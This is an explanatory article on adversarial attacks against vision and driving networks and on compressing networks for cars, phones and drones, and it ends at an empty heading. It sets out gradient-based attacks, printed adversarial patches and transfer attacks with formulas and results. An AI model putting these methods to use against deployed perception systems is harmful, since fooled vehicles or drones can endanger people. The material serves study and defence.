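# Adversarial robustness of neural networks in self-driving cars, smartphones and drones

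## What is an adversarial example, and how are networks made small enough for a device?

Self-driving cars, smartphones and drones use neural networks to interpret data from their cameras and other sensors. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with constants called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many labelled examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match the labels. The trained network often runs on an embedded device, a computer built into the product with fixed limits on power, memory and cost. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a network keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its input to cause a mistake.

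This subject combines two areas of research. The first covers how attackers construct misleading inputs and how networks can resist them, and the second covers how to shrink a network to fit the hardware.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Let x be the original input, such as an image written out as a list of pixel values, and let δ be a list of changes of the same length. The altered input is

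x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to each input value. Researchers often set it at 8/255. A digital image usually stores each color value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add the condition that the true class stays the same, meaning that a person would still label the altered image correctly. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

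*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the original image scores w·x, an image altered by δ scores w·x + w·δ. When no input may change by more than ε, the attacker makes w·δ as large as possible by raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. Each input then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so the total shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

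A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three for each pixel. If the average absolute weight is 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. In a classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a shift of that size can raise the probability from 9% to 91%. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the upward and downward pushes mostly cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and each input moves by ε in a random direction, the score typically shifts by about 0.012.

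Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, the error rate rose to 99%.

They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers build them to behave mostly linearly. That part of the argument has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. A newer explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so changing one concept also changes others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that it may be the primary cause.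 Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability, and that other causes may exist too. The question was still open in August 2026, according to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), but neither attacks nor defences depend on the answer.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker can use a deep network's gradient even though no single list of weights leads from input to score. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network with weights θ is on input x with correct label y. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight. An attacker uses the same method to compute how it changes with each input value. The result, ∇ₓL, is a list of slopes that shows whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the loss.

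The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step of full size in that direction:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the linear recipe with local slopes in place of weights, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Making the budget sixteen times larger caused few extra errors, probably because slopes measured at the original image are a poor guide to the loss farther away.

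Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and measuring the slopes afresh at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the limit. The search often starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by restarting the search 100,000 times for each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence is empirical and does not rule out rare inputs with higher loss that such searches miss.

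### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change to a given image that makes the loss largest. In the outer part, the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data (E denotes the average). In practice, the developer attacks a batch of images using the current weights, updates the weights using the attacked images and their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch.

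A network's clean accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy is the share that are correct on inputs altered by a specified attack.

The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends heavily on the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained against the one-step method on handwritten digits, and the error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. Kurakin and colleagues scaled one-step training up to ImageNet. At ε = 8/255, their network correctly classified 74.5% of one-step adversarial examples but only 3.0% of many-step ones.

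Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD during training, with seven steps per image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack at ε = 8/255. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. The seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to every weight update, so training takes several times as long.

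Robustness has improved since then but is still incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, at the same budget of 8/255. The best ordinary network had 99.5% clean accuracy. Adversarial training also tends to require a larger network, which is harder to fit on a small device.

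Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. The one-step results on ImageNet looked excellent, but the networks did less well against a stronger attack. Robust accuracy can also be misleading because of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because the attack cannot compute a useful gradient.

### Patches

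Limiting the change to each pixel to ε suits an attacker who can edit the image itself. Someone beside a road usually cannot do that, but could put up a sticker that acts as an adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern that fools a network when a camera captures it. A patch covers a small part of the image but can change the pixels there by any amount, so training a network against small changes across the whole image does not guarantee that it will resist patches.

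In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues produced patches that work in scenes the attacker has never seen. The attacker cannot know where the camera will be, so the team optimized the pattern to maximize the average log-probability of a chosen class over many images, positions, sizes and rotations. In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After the team placed a printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

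The team that designed the patch argues that a classifier learns to find the most conspicuous item because it must pick one label for a picture containing several things, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. The patch was less effective against a phone application the team had not designed it for, and worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

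### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all the network's weights and can compute the gradients above exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can access only the network's outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks more broadly, with the attacker also knowing the training data, and calls attacks with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, gray-box. According to NIST, white-box tests mainly serve to evaluate a system against the worst case.

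Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, distinguish black-box attacks that use the network's numerical scores, those that use only its final label, and those that rely on transfer. Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the example on a surrogate model, a copy or imitation of the target whose weights are available, and then presents it to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting as one in which the attacker prepares the attack without querying the target.

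Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images using the network ResNet-50 as the surrogate, then tested other networks on the attacked images. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual size. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 48.2 | 11.9 |
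| Same method, ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 14.5 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 90.6 |

Taking more steps made the plain attack nearly perfect on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but worse on the other networks. The extra steps fit the example to quirks of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction, reduces this overfitting. OPS, which adds random transformations and perturbations during the search, largely removes it. OPS fooled MobileNet-v2, a network designed for phones, on 98.6% of images. It also fooled ViT, whose architecture is quite different from the surrogate's.

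Attacks also transfer better when the surrogate resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues tested this with a seven-step attack on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it used those of a copy trained without adversarial examples. In small synthetic networks, Stevinson and colleagues saw transfer rates rise from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements of features became more alike.

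### Quantization

Developers usually train networks with 16- or 32-bit numbers. Quantization stores and computes those numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, give the common scheme, which for a weight w is:

q = clamp(round(w/s) + z, q_min, q_max)

ŵ = s(q − z)

The first line turns the weight into an integer q. The step size s is the gap between neighboring values that the device can represent, z is the integer that stands for zero, and the clamp replaces any integer outside the available range with the nearest limit. With 8 bits the integers typically run from −128 to 127, and with 4 bits from −8 to 7. The second line converts the integer back into ŵ, the approximation that the network uses.

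For weights between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008 (2/255) at 8 bits and about 0.13 (2/15) at 4 bits. With z set to zero, a weight of 0.30 becomes the integer 38 at 8 bits, which converts back to 0.298. At 4 bits it becomes 2, which converts back to 0.267. Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, or about 0.004 at 8 bits and 0.07 at 4 bits.

Engineers also have to choose the range. If one weight equals 4 and all the others lie between −1 and 1, a range wide enough for the outlier makes every step four times as large as a range of −1 to 1 would. The narrower range, however, reduces the outlier to 1. One remedy is to give each output channel of a layer its own step size.

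*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the chipmaker Qualcomm, reports that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for stored values by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. A network with 25 million weights shrinks from 100 megabytes to 25 at 8 bits and 12.5 at 4 bits. The reduction in computation requires quantizing the activations (the intermediate values passed between layers) as well, so that the chip can multiply integers by integers. Energy use also falls, because multiplying, adding and moving data account for most of the energy a network uses when it runs.

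There are two main ways to quantize a network. Post-training quantization converts a finished network with little or no further data, and Nagel and colleagues found it sufficient in most cases at 8 bits. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it, which helps most at 4 bits and below. Rounding is a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so it gives training no useful gradient. The usual fix is the straight-through estimator, a crude but generally effective method that rounds on the forward pass and ignores the rounding on the backward pass.

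### Pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights or whole filters. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) describes the simplest version as setting every weight below some threshold to zero. Developers often retrain the network afterward so that the remaining weights can compensate.

Removing individual weights leaves zeros scattered through the network. If 90% of the weights are zero, the device can in principle store only the remaining 10%, but it also has to record their positions. The network runs faster only if the chip or its software can skip the zeros.

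Filter pruning gives up some of that flexibility for a more regular result. A filter is a small block of weights that scans the image, or an earlier layer's output, for one pattern and produces one channel of output. As Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, removing a filter also removes its output channel, which makes the matching weights in the next layer useless. For example, a layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 weights over 64 input channels has 36,864 weights. Halving the number of filters in both this layer and the one before it leaves 32 filters over 32 channels, with 9,216 weights. Storage and multiplications in that layer both fall to a quarter, and ordinary hardware gets the full benefit because the result is just a smaller layer.

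### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. An ordinary label gives only the picture's class, such as truck. A teacher might output 85% truck, 14% bus and 1% everything else. The student learns to reproduce all of those numbers, so it also learns some of what the teacher has learned about which classes resemble each other.

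The storage saved depends on the size of the student network the developer chooses. A student with a tenth of the teacher's weights takes a tenth of the storage at the same precision, and the teacher never has to fit on the device. The method requires extra computation beforehand, because someone must train the teacher and then run it over the training data. A student that is too small will not match the teacher's accuracy.

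Developers can combine these methods. If a developer prunes the 25-million-weight network to a quarter of its weights by removing filters, then quantizes the remaining weights to 8 bits, the network shrinks from 100 megabytes to 6.25.

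## Why must the network run on the device, and what does the hardware allow?

Compression would matter much less if a car or phone could send its data to a data center and wait for the answer. Some products do this; Apple, for example, runs its larger language models on servers and its smaller ones on the phone. A moving vehicle is less able to rely on a data center because it has to react quickly, its connection can fail, and its sensors produce more data than a mobile network can easily carry. On phones, privacy is often the stronger reason to compute locally.

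### Why not use a server?

If a mobile network takes 100 ms to carry an image to a server and return the result, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) moves 3 meters in that time, not counting the time needed for computation. A driving system could perhaps tolerate that delay if it were constant, but mobile networks slow down unpredictably and the car needs every result on time. In *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019) considered local processing mandatory for applications that have to keep working at all times, such as self-driving cars and autonomous drones.

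Connections also fail completely. In May 2022 the robotaxi company Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes, according to internal documents that Wired described. The cars stopped in the street, and staff could not see where they were or steer them aside remotely. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a related problem for Waymo. Its robotaxis passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, by the company's count, but some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

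In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. Some manufacturers have responded with onboard networks that track a target and steer the drone for the last part of the flight after the link is lost. The pilot can no longer see the video by then, so can't correct the network if something in the scene fools it.

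Even when the connection works, it is usually too slow to send raw camera data. One uncompressed color image of 1920 × 1080 pixels takes up 6.2 megabytes, so four cameras taking ten images a second produce about 250 megabytes, or 2 gigabits, every second. Mobile connections typically upload tens of megabits per second. Video compression can close much of that gap, but it takes time and discards detail. Many cars on the same road would also have to share the radio capacity.

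A phone user can usually wait half a second for an answer, so privacy is a stronger reason than speed to run the network on the phone. Photographs, messages and voice recordings that never leave the phone cannot leak from someone else's server. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that companies have similar concerns, as well as legal ones, about sending confidential data to outside providers.

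A network can also be split between the device and a server. Isakov and colleagues describe an experiment in which a device ran the first few layers of an image network and sent the intermediate result to a server. This used less power than either running the whole network on the device or sending the original image. But a split network stops working when the connection fails, so it is poorly suited to steering.

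### What the hardware offers

Embedded devices differ enormously in what they can run, and the computers in self-driving cars are at the top end. NVIDIA (2025) lists its DRIVE AGX Thor developer kit with 64 GB of memory and up to 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, compared with 254 trillion for the previous generation, from 2021. The Thor kit draws 350 watts and weighs about 6 kg.

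For robots and other autonomous machines, including larger drones, NVIDIA sells smaller modules under the name Jetson. One of these, the Jetson T4000, has 64 GB of memory and a power range of 40 to 70 watts. If a drone needs 100 watts to stay in the air, adding a 40-watt computer shortens its flight by almost 30%, even before counting the module's weight.

High-end phones have less memory. The iPhones that run Apple's largest on-device model have around 12 GB, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, and the model shares it with the operating system and other apps. Qualcomm, which makes chips for many Android phones, advertises speeds of up to 220 tokens per second for language models on its current hardware. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Models that handle images also turn them into tokens.

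Microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors and appliances, are more limited still. STMicroelectronics lists its STM32N6, a microcontroller with a built-in neural network accelerator, at 4.2 megabytes of internal memory and 600 billion operations per second. Even the compressed 6.25-megabyte network from the previous section would not fit in that memory, so its weights would have to be stored in a separate, slower memory chip.

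### Memory, power and cost

A model's memory needs are fairly easy to estimate. Simplifying the formula that Huang and colleagues give:

memory in bytes ≈ (number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + cache + overhead

Parameters are the numbers learned during training, and nearly all of them are weights. The cache holds intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed, so that the model does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the input. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 20 GB to store them at 16 bits each, 10 GB at 8 bits and 5 GB at 4 bits.

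A model that fits in memory can still be slow, because the chip also has to read the weights. A language model normally writes one token at a time and reads nearly all of its weights for each one. The T4000 can move 273 GB per second between its memory and its processor. Reading 20 GB of weights therefore takes 73 ms per token, and a 16-token sentence takes at least 1.2 seconds, however fast the processor can multiply. With 4-bit weights, the reading takes 18 ms per token, or about 0.3 seconds for the sentence.

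NVIDIA's product range fits this explanation. The larger Jetson T5000 has twice the memory of the T4000 but the same memory bandwidth, 273 GB per second, so it can hold a bigger model but can't generate text any faster. NVIDIA has also announced a cheaper module, the T3000, which has the same bandwidth as the T5000 but can perform only 865 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with the T5000's 2,070 trillion. The company expects the two to run language and driving models at similar speeds.

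When processing the input, by contrast, the model handles thousands of image and text tokens together, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for many tokens. Calculation speed is usually the limit here, so quantizing only the weights helps much less.

Power use constrains a phone more than a car. Running a 350-watt computer for eight hours uses 2.8 kilowatt-hours, a noticeable but manageable share of an electric car's battery. A phone battery that holds 15 watt-hours would last only three hours at 5 watts. All of that energy turns into heat, and a phone has no fan. When the chip gets too hot, it slows down, so a speed measured over a few seconds may not last.

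Manufacturers also care about the price of each unit. At launch the T5000 cost $2,999 and the T4000 $1,999, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*. Across 100,000 vehicles, that $1,000 difference adds up to $100 million. Memory has become a large part of the cost. NVIDIA promotes the 32 GB T3000 partly as a response to high memory prices, and reports that the robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their software's memory use by up to 15 GB so they could buy a 32 GB module instead of a 64 GB one. Any defence that needs a second network or repeated runs must fit within the same limits on memory, time and money.

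### FlashDrive: speeding up a driving model

Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters, shows how these limits affect a modern driving system. It is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images, reasons in text and outputs a driving path or other action. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured 717 ms per decision on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card, and reduced this to 151 ms. At 30 m/s, a car travels 21.5 meters in 717 ms and 4.5 meters in 151 ms.

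The delay comes from four stages, which run one after another:

| Stage | What the model does | Original (ms) | FlashDrive (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Turns camera images into tokens | 87.0 | 12.0 |
| Prefill | Processes all the image and text tokens together | 165.3 | 47.2 |
| Reasoning | Writes a short text about the scene and the planned maneuver | 271.7 | 45.3 |
| Path | Computes the route the car should follow | 192.9 | 46.9 |
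| Total | | 716.9 | 151.4 |

Some of the original delay came from waiting rather than from the model's calculations. A graphics card runs hundreds of small jobs for each decision, and it often sat idle until the main processor sent the next one. Li and colleagues recorded the sequence of jobs so that the card could replay it without waiting, and merged some of the small jobs into larger ones. These changes alone reduced the total delay to 513 ms.

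**Encoding and prefill.** For each decision, the model processes the last four images from each of four cameras. By the next decision, only one image per camera is new, but the original software processed all sixteen again. FlashDrive processes the four new images and reuses the cached results for the other twelve, which makes both stages more than three times as fast.

The cached results are only an approximation, because the model computed them when the surrounding images were slightly different. Reusing them without further training raised the average error of the predicted path from 1.72 to 2.04 meters. Li and colleagues then retrained only the part of the model that produces the path, which reduced the error to 1.73 meters. Retraining the vision and language part instead increased the error to 4.69 meters.

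Alpamayo's reasoning texts average about 16 tokens and follow a fairly fixed template, which makes them easy to predict. FlashDrive adds a small two-layer network that predicts eight tokens at once. The large model checks all eight in one pass and accepts them up to the first that differs from its own prediction. Each pass yields 5.6 usable tokens on average, so a typical text takes about three passes instead of sixteen. The saving is large because the model reads its weights once per pass.

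The final part of the model turns random noise into a driving path in eight steps. At each step, a network computes the direction in which to adjust the path. Li and colleagues found that this direction changes a lot in the first and last steps but hardly at all in between. In their interpretation, the early steps settle the broad choice, such as which lane to take, and the last ones make the path physically plausible. FlashDrive reuses the previous direction in four of the eight steps, which cuts this stage from 114 to 48 ms after the software improvements.

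These changes bring the total to 176 ms, and quantization accounts for the rest of the reduction. FlashDrive stores the weights of the vision and language part in 4 bits and computes with 8-bit activations. The smaller weights shorten the reasoning stage, which is limited mainly by reading from memory, and the 8-bit activations shorten prefill, which is limited mainly by arithmetic. Li and colleagues left the part that produces the path at 16 bits because rounding errors affect its output most.

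Quantization saved only 25 ms, but it cut the memory needed to generate six candidate paths from 31.6 GB with the original 16-bit weights to 18.3 GB. The 13.3 GB reduction is about what one would expect from shrinking roughly nine billion weights from two bytes to half a byte each. Neither of the two consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory could generate six paths with the original version, but both could with FlashDrive. The original would leave almost no memory free on a 32 GB module.

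### Did the faster model still drive well?

Li and colleagues compared the predicted paths with those human drivers took over the next 6.4 seconds. When the model predicted a single path, the average error fell from 1.71 to 1.57 meters. When it predicted six and only the best was counted, the average error rose from 0.77 to 0.84 meters. Both changes are small, but the second suggests that the faster model may be a little less likely to include a very good path among its six.

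They also ran a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it sees next. This matters because a small steering error can put the car somewhere the recorded driver never went. In 100 simulated scenes, the collision rate fell from 0.19 to 0.15 and the rate of leaving the road fell from 0.41 to 0.32, while the wrong-lane rate rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Li and colleagues describe the faster version as the safer driver, but the difference in collisions comes to about four scenes and could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that the shortcuts did no obvious damage. The original model's rates are also far too high for a real road. Because these were ordinary scenes, the results cannot show whether the shortcuts make the model easier to attack.

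The larger reservation is that the RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation card with more than six times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's embedded Thor chips. On a Jetson Thor, Alpamayo 1.5 originally needed 3,770 ms for one path. FlashDrive cut that to 944 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s covers 28 meters. For six paths, which Li and colleagues consider closer to what a real system would use, FlashDrive cut the time from 14.6 to 1.5 seconds, during which the car covers 46 meters. The DRIVE version of Thor for cars has the same memory bandwidth as the Jetson modules, so it would probably not be much faster at the reasoning stage.

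By these figures, a server with the workstation card could return a single path in about 250 ms with a 100 ms network delay, well before the embedded computer had finished. The case for running a model of this size in the car therefore depends more on unreliable connections and the volume of camera data than on average speed.

### Distillation: using a smaller model instead

FlashDrive speeds up the large model, while distillation replaces it with a smaller one. Two projects from 2026 distilled driving models and tested the results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The benchmark's driving score combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other violations.

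*RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distilled SimLingo, a driving model that uses one front camera and can comment on its driving in text, into a small network. The small network learned to match SimLingo's internal image features, its planned route and speed, and the probabilities it assigned to each word. It reached a driving score of 85.19, against 85.07 for SimLingo and 34.05 for the same small network trained without distillation.

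The headline result is a 45-fold speedup, from 1,544 ms per image for SimLingo, the teacher, to 34 ms for the student. However, SimLingo was also writing text and the student was not. A version of SimLingo without language already took only 41 ms and scored slightly higher, at 85.94. When the student also wrote text, it took 196 ms, about eight times as fast as SimLingo on the same task. Most of the 45-fold speedup therefore comes from not writing text while driving. The student can still explain its decisions afterward from recorded images.

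*Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) compresses ORION, a driving model that includes a language model with 7 billion parameters. ORION can drive without generating text because its planner uses only the language model's internal numbers. *Orion-Lite* therefore replaces the whole language model with a six-layer network of 0.1 billion parameters, trained to produce similar numbers. This cut memory use from 31 to 8 GB and the time per decision from 806 to 267 ms.

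The student's driving score was 80.6, compared with 77.7 for its teacher. Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's outputs were a gentler training target than recorded routes alone and so reduced overfitting. But the share of routes completed successfully rose only from 54.6% to 55.5%, or about two routes out of 220, and the student drove less smoothly.

Orion-Lite still benefits from the large language model, because it kept ORION's image-processing network, which had learned alongside that model. A version of the student trained only on recorded routes scored 77.4 with this network, but 54.3 when Gu and colleagues substituted a general-purpose image network without retraining it. Much of the teacher's knowledge seems to have ended up in the image network that the student inherited. That network now also takes up most of the running time, so replacing the language model made reasoning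 150 times as fast but the whole system only three times as fast.

The speeds of the two student models are not directly comparable, because Huang, Hua and colleagues measured theirs on an A100, a data center chip, while Gu and colleagues used an A6000 workstation card. The setup matters a lot, since SimLingo took 1,544 ms in the first study and is listed at 4,139 ms in the second. Neither study reports times on an embedded device.

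Distillation looks like the more promising route to a model that fits in a car, because it removes most of the weights rather than reading them more efficiently. However, the evidence so far comes from the kinds of scene in the benchmark. Gu and colleagues call for tests in rarer and more complex situations, where a large language model's broad knowledge should help most.

### Language models on phones

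Phones already run language models. In April 2026, Google (2026) said its on-device model, Gemini Nano, was on over 140 million devices. The third version runs on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). Google based the fourth on two small open models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B.

Google's *Gemma 4* lists the E2B file at 2.58 GB and the E4B file at 3.65 GB, and reports their speeds on a Galaxy S26 Ultra. On the phone's graphics processor, E2B generates 52 tokens per second and E4B generates 22, and both start answering in under a second. On the main processor, they still generate 47 and 18 tokens per second, but the first token takes 1.8 and 5.3 seconds to appear. As with the driving model, faster arithmetic speeds up input processing a lot and text generation much less.

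One of the two on-device models in the generation Apple introduced in 2026 has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Its predecessor stored each weight in 2 bits, as described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). At that size, 3 billion weights would take about 0.75 GB, compared with 6 GB at 16 bits each. Apple used quantization-aware training for both generations.

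The other model has 20 billion parameters, which would fill 10 GB even at 4 bits each and leave little room for anything else on a phone with 12 GB. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion parameters needed at a time into working memory. Mixture-of-experts models like this one normally use different parts for every token, but flash is too slow for that. If flash delivered 4 GB per second, loading 1 GB of new weights would take a quarter of a second, which is acceptable once per request but not once per token. Apple's model instead selects its parts when it first processes the request and changes them only occasionally while answering.

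Qualcomm's newest phone chip, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6, also relies on this kind of design. Android Authority reports that the company promises support for models with up to 30 billion parameters, and tbreak adds that Qualcomm's example uses about 3 billion of them at a time. Using fewer parameters at a time saves computation and memory traffic, but the full model must still be stored, and at 4 bits per parameter it would take up 15 GB.

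Developers are also becoming more selective about where they use low precision. A later version of Gemma 4 E2B needs only about 1 GB of memory, according to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*. Google stored some of the parts that generate tokens in 2 bits and kept what it calls the core reasoning layers at higher precision. Similarly, Li and colleagues left the path-producing part of the driving model at 16 bits. Both teams chose the precision to preserve quality on ordinary inputs.

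## Does lower numerical precision make a network easier to fool?

Developers usually test a quantized network on ordinary images, which shows whether it still recognizes a clear photograph of a truck but not whether it resists attack as well as the original. Unlike pruning, quantization keeps every weight, but rounding the weights slightly changes the network and the mistakes it makes. Rounding the activations can also either erase an attacker's small change or make it larger.

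### How rounding shrinks or enlarges a perturbation

Suppose a device rounds activations to the nearest whole number, and one activation is 2.2 for an unaltered image. The device stores it as 2. If an attack raises the activation to 2.3, the device still stores 2 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 2.6, the device stores 3, so rounding turns a change of 0.4 into a change of 1.

The starting value also matters, because an activation of 2.45 would cross the threshold at 2.5 with a change of only 0.1. If activations were spread evenly between thresholds, a change of 0.1 would push about one in ten of them across. Rounding would erase the other nine changes and make the tenth ten times as large, so the average change would stay the same. Activations in a real network are not spread evenly, so researchers have to measure which effect is larger.

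In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They measured how far the activations after the first layer moved, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the movement for budgets up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger ones, including the usual budget of 8/255.

Later layers make the problem worse because small changes add up in each layer, much as they do in a linear classifier. Lin and colleagues found that the perturbation grew relative to the activations from layer to layer, and grew more when the network used fewer bits.

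Rounding a network's weights causes errors even without an attacker. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) describes how each layer adds its own rounding error, which later layers can amplify until the output is wrong.

### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues' remedy, Defensive Quantization, limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. That limit is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number k for which

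‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ k ‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of the constants for its layers. If 28 layers each have a constant of 1.2, a difference could grow by a factor of up to 165. If each has a constant of 1, it cannot grow at all.

To keep the constants near 1, the method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_ordinary + (β/2) Σ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖²

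Here Wₗ is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. When WᵀW equals I, multiplying a difference d by W leaves its length unchanged, because ‖Wd‖² = dᵀWᵀWd = ‖d‖². The perturbation is then more likely to stay small enough for rounding to remove.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a CIFAR-10 network on clean images and under the one-step fast gradient sign attack at ε = 8/255.

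| Precision of activations | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Defensive, clean | Defensive, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8 | 39.3 | 95.9 | 49.1 |
| 5 bits | 94.7 | 30.2 | 95.8 | 51.8 |
| 4 bits | 93.9 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 bits | 92.8 | 14.1 | 95.6 | 51.3 |
| 2 bits | 84.9 | 8.5 | 95.6 | 50.4 |
| 1 bit | 42.0 | 9.0 | 95.8 | 51.3 |

Ordinary quantization to 5 bits barely changed accuracy on clean images but lowered accuracy under attack by 9 points. At 4 bits, accuracy under attack fell by half. With the penalty, precision made little difference. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which alone raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 49.1%. Rounding added at most 2.7 points.

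The method helped much less against stronger attacks. Under ten-step PGD at the same budget, a 1-bit network with Defensive Quantization kept 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary full-precision network. It was more useful when combined with PGD adversarial training, raising robust accuracy from 44% to 50%. When Lin and colleagues tested PGD examples made with a separately trained network, the network with Defensive Quantization alone did worse than the ordinary one, keeping 50% accuracy compared with 64%.

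### Gradient masking

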